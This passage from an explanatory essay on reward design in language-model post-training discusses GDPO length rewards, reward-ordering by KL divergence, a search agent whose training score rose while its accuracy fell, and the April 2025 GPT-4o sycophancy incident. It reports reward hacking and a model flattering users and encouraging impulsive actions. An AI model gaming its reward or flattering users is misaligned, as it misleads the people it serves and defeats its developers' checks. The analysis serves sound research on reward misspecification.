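Only the combination of GDPO and the conditional reward beat the untrained model's accuracy.

With a separate length reward, cutting its weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of over-long answers on AIME by at most 1.3 percentage points. The share clearly rose only at 0.25. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that weights work badly when one reward is much easier to earn than the other. But training that optimised the weighted sum well could also produce this pattern. Of the two GDPO policies in the table, the one trained with the conditional reward, which counts length only in correct answers, is 4.6 points more accurate but exceeds the limit 12.1 points more often. A weighted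 sum therefore favours it only when the length weight is below about 0.38 of the accuracy weight, so we would expect little change at 0.5 and a larger one at 0.25. With the conditional reward, the share of over-long answers rose steadily as the length weight fell, which gave finer control.

To decide which reward comes first, Li and colleagues train briefly on each reward alone and choose the one that moves the policy least from its starting point, measured by KL divergence per token. This method picked correctness in every setting they tested, and the other rewards moved the Qwen models 2.8 to 23 times as far. But it could also pick an uninformative reward, since a reward that gives every answer the same score wouldn't move the policy at all.

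The rule also works only if some answers are correct. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes a search agent trained on a weighted sum of correctness and four measures of good searching. The training score rose to about 0.50 while exact-match accuracy fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. Making the other four terms depend on correctness stopped this, but Verma warns that those terms have almost no effect if nearly every answer is wrong. The developer then has to give partial credit or first train the model on worked examples.

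### Sycophancy in GPT-4o

A similar problem affected ChatGPT users in April 2025, when OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, alongside changes involving memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believed that together they "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The company also noted that user feedback can favour agreeable answers.

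Adding a reward to the sum can change which answer scores higher, even if the primary reward is as accurate as before. Suppose the primary reward has a weight of 0.7 and scores a flattering answer 1 point below an honest one, while the other rewards score them equally. The honest answer leads by 0.7. The developer then adds user ratings with a weight of 0.3 and scales down the old weights to make room, so the primary reward's weight falls to 0.49. If the ratings favour the flattering answer by 2 points, it now leads by 0.3 × 2 − 0.49 = 0.11.

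This case counts against the idea that adding proxies is enough to reduce misspecification. Suitable weights may still have existed, since a smaller weight on user ratings might have kept their benefits without the flattery. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no test that separated the new reward from the other changes, so we can't tell how much each contributed. The company still held that more comprehensive reward signals produce better models.

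OpenAI also missed the problem in its checks before release. Automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because of the users' response. User approval therefore influenced both the training and the decision to release the model.
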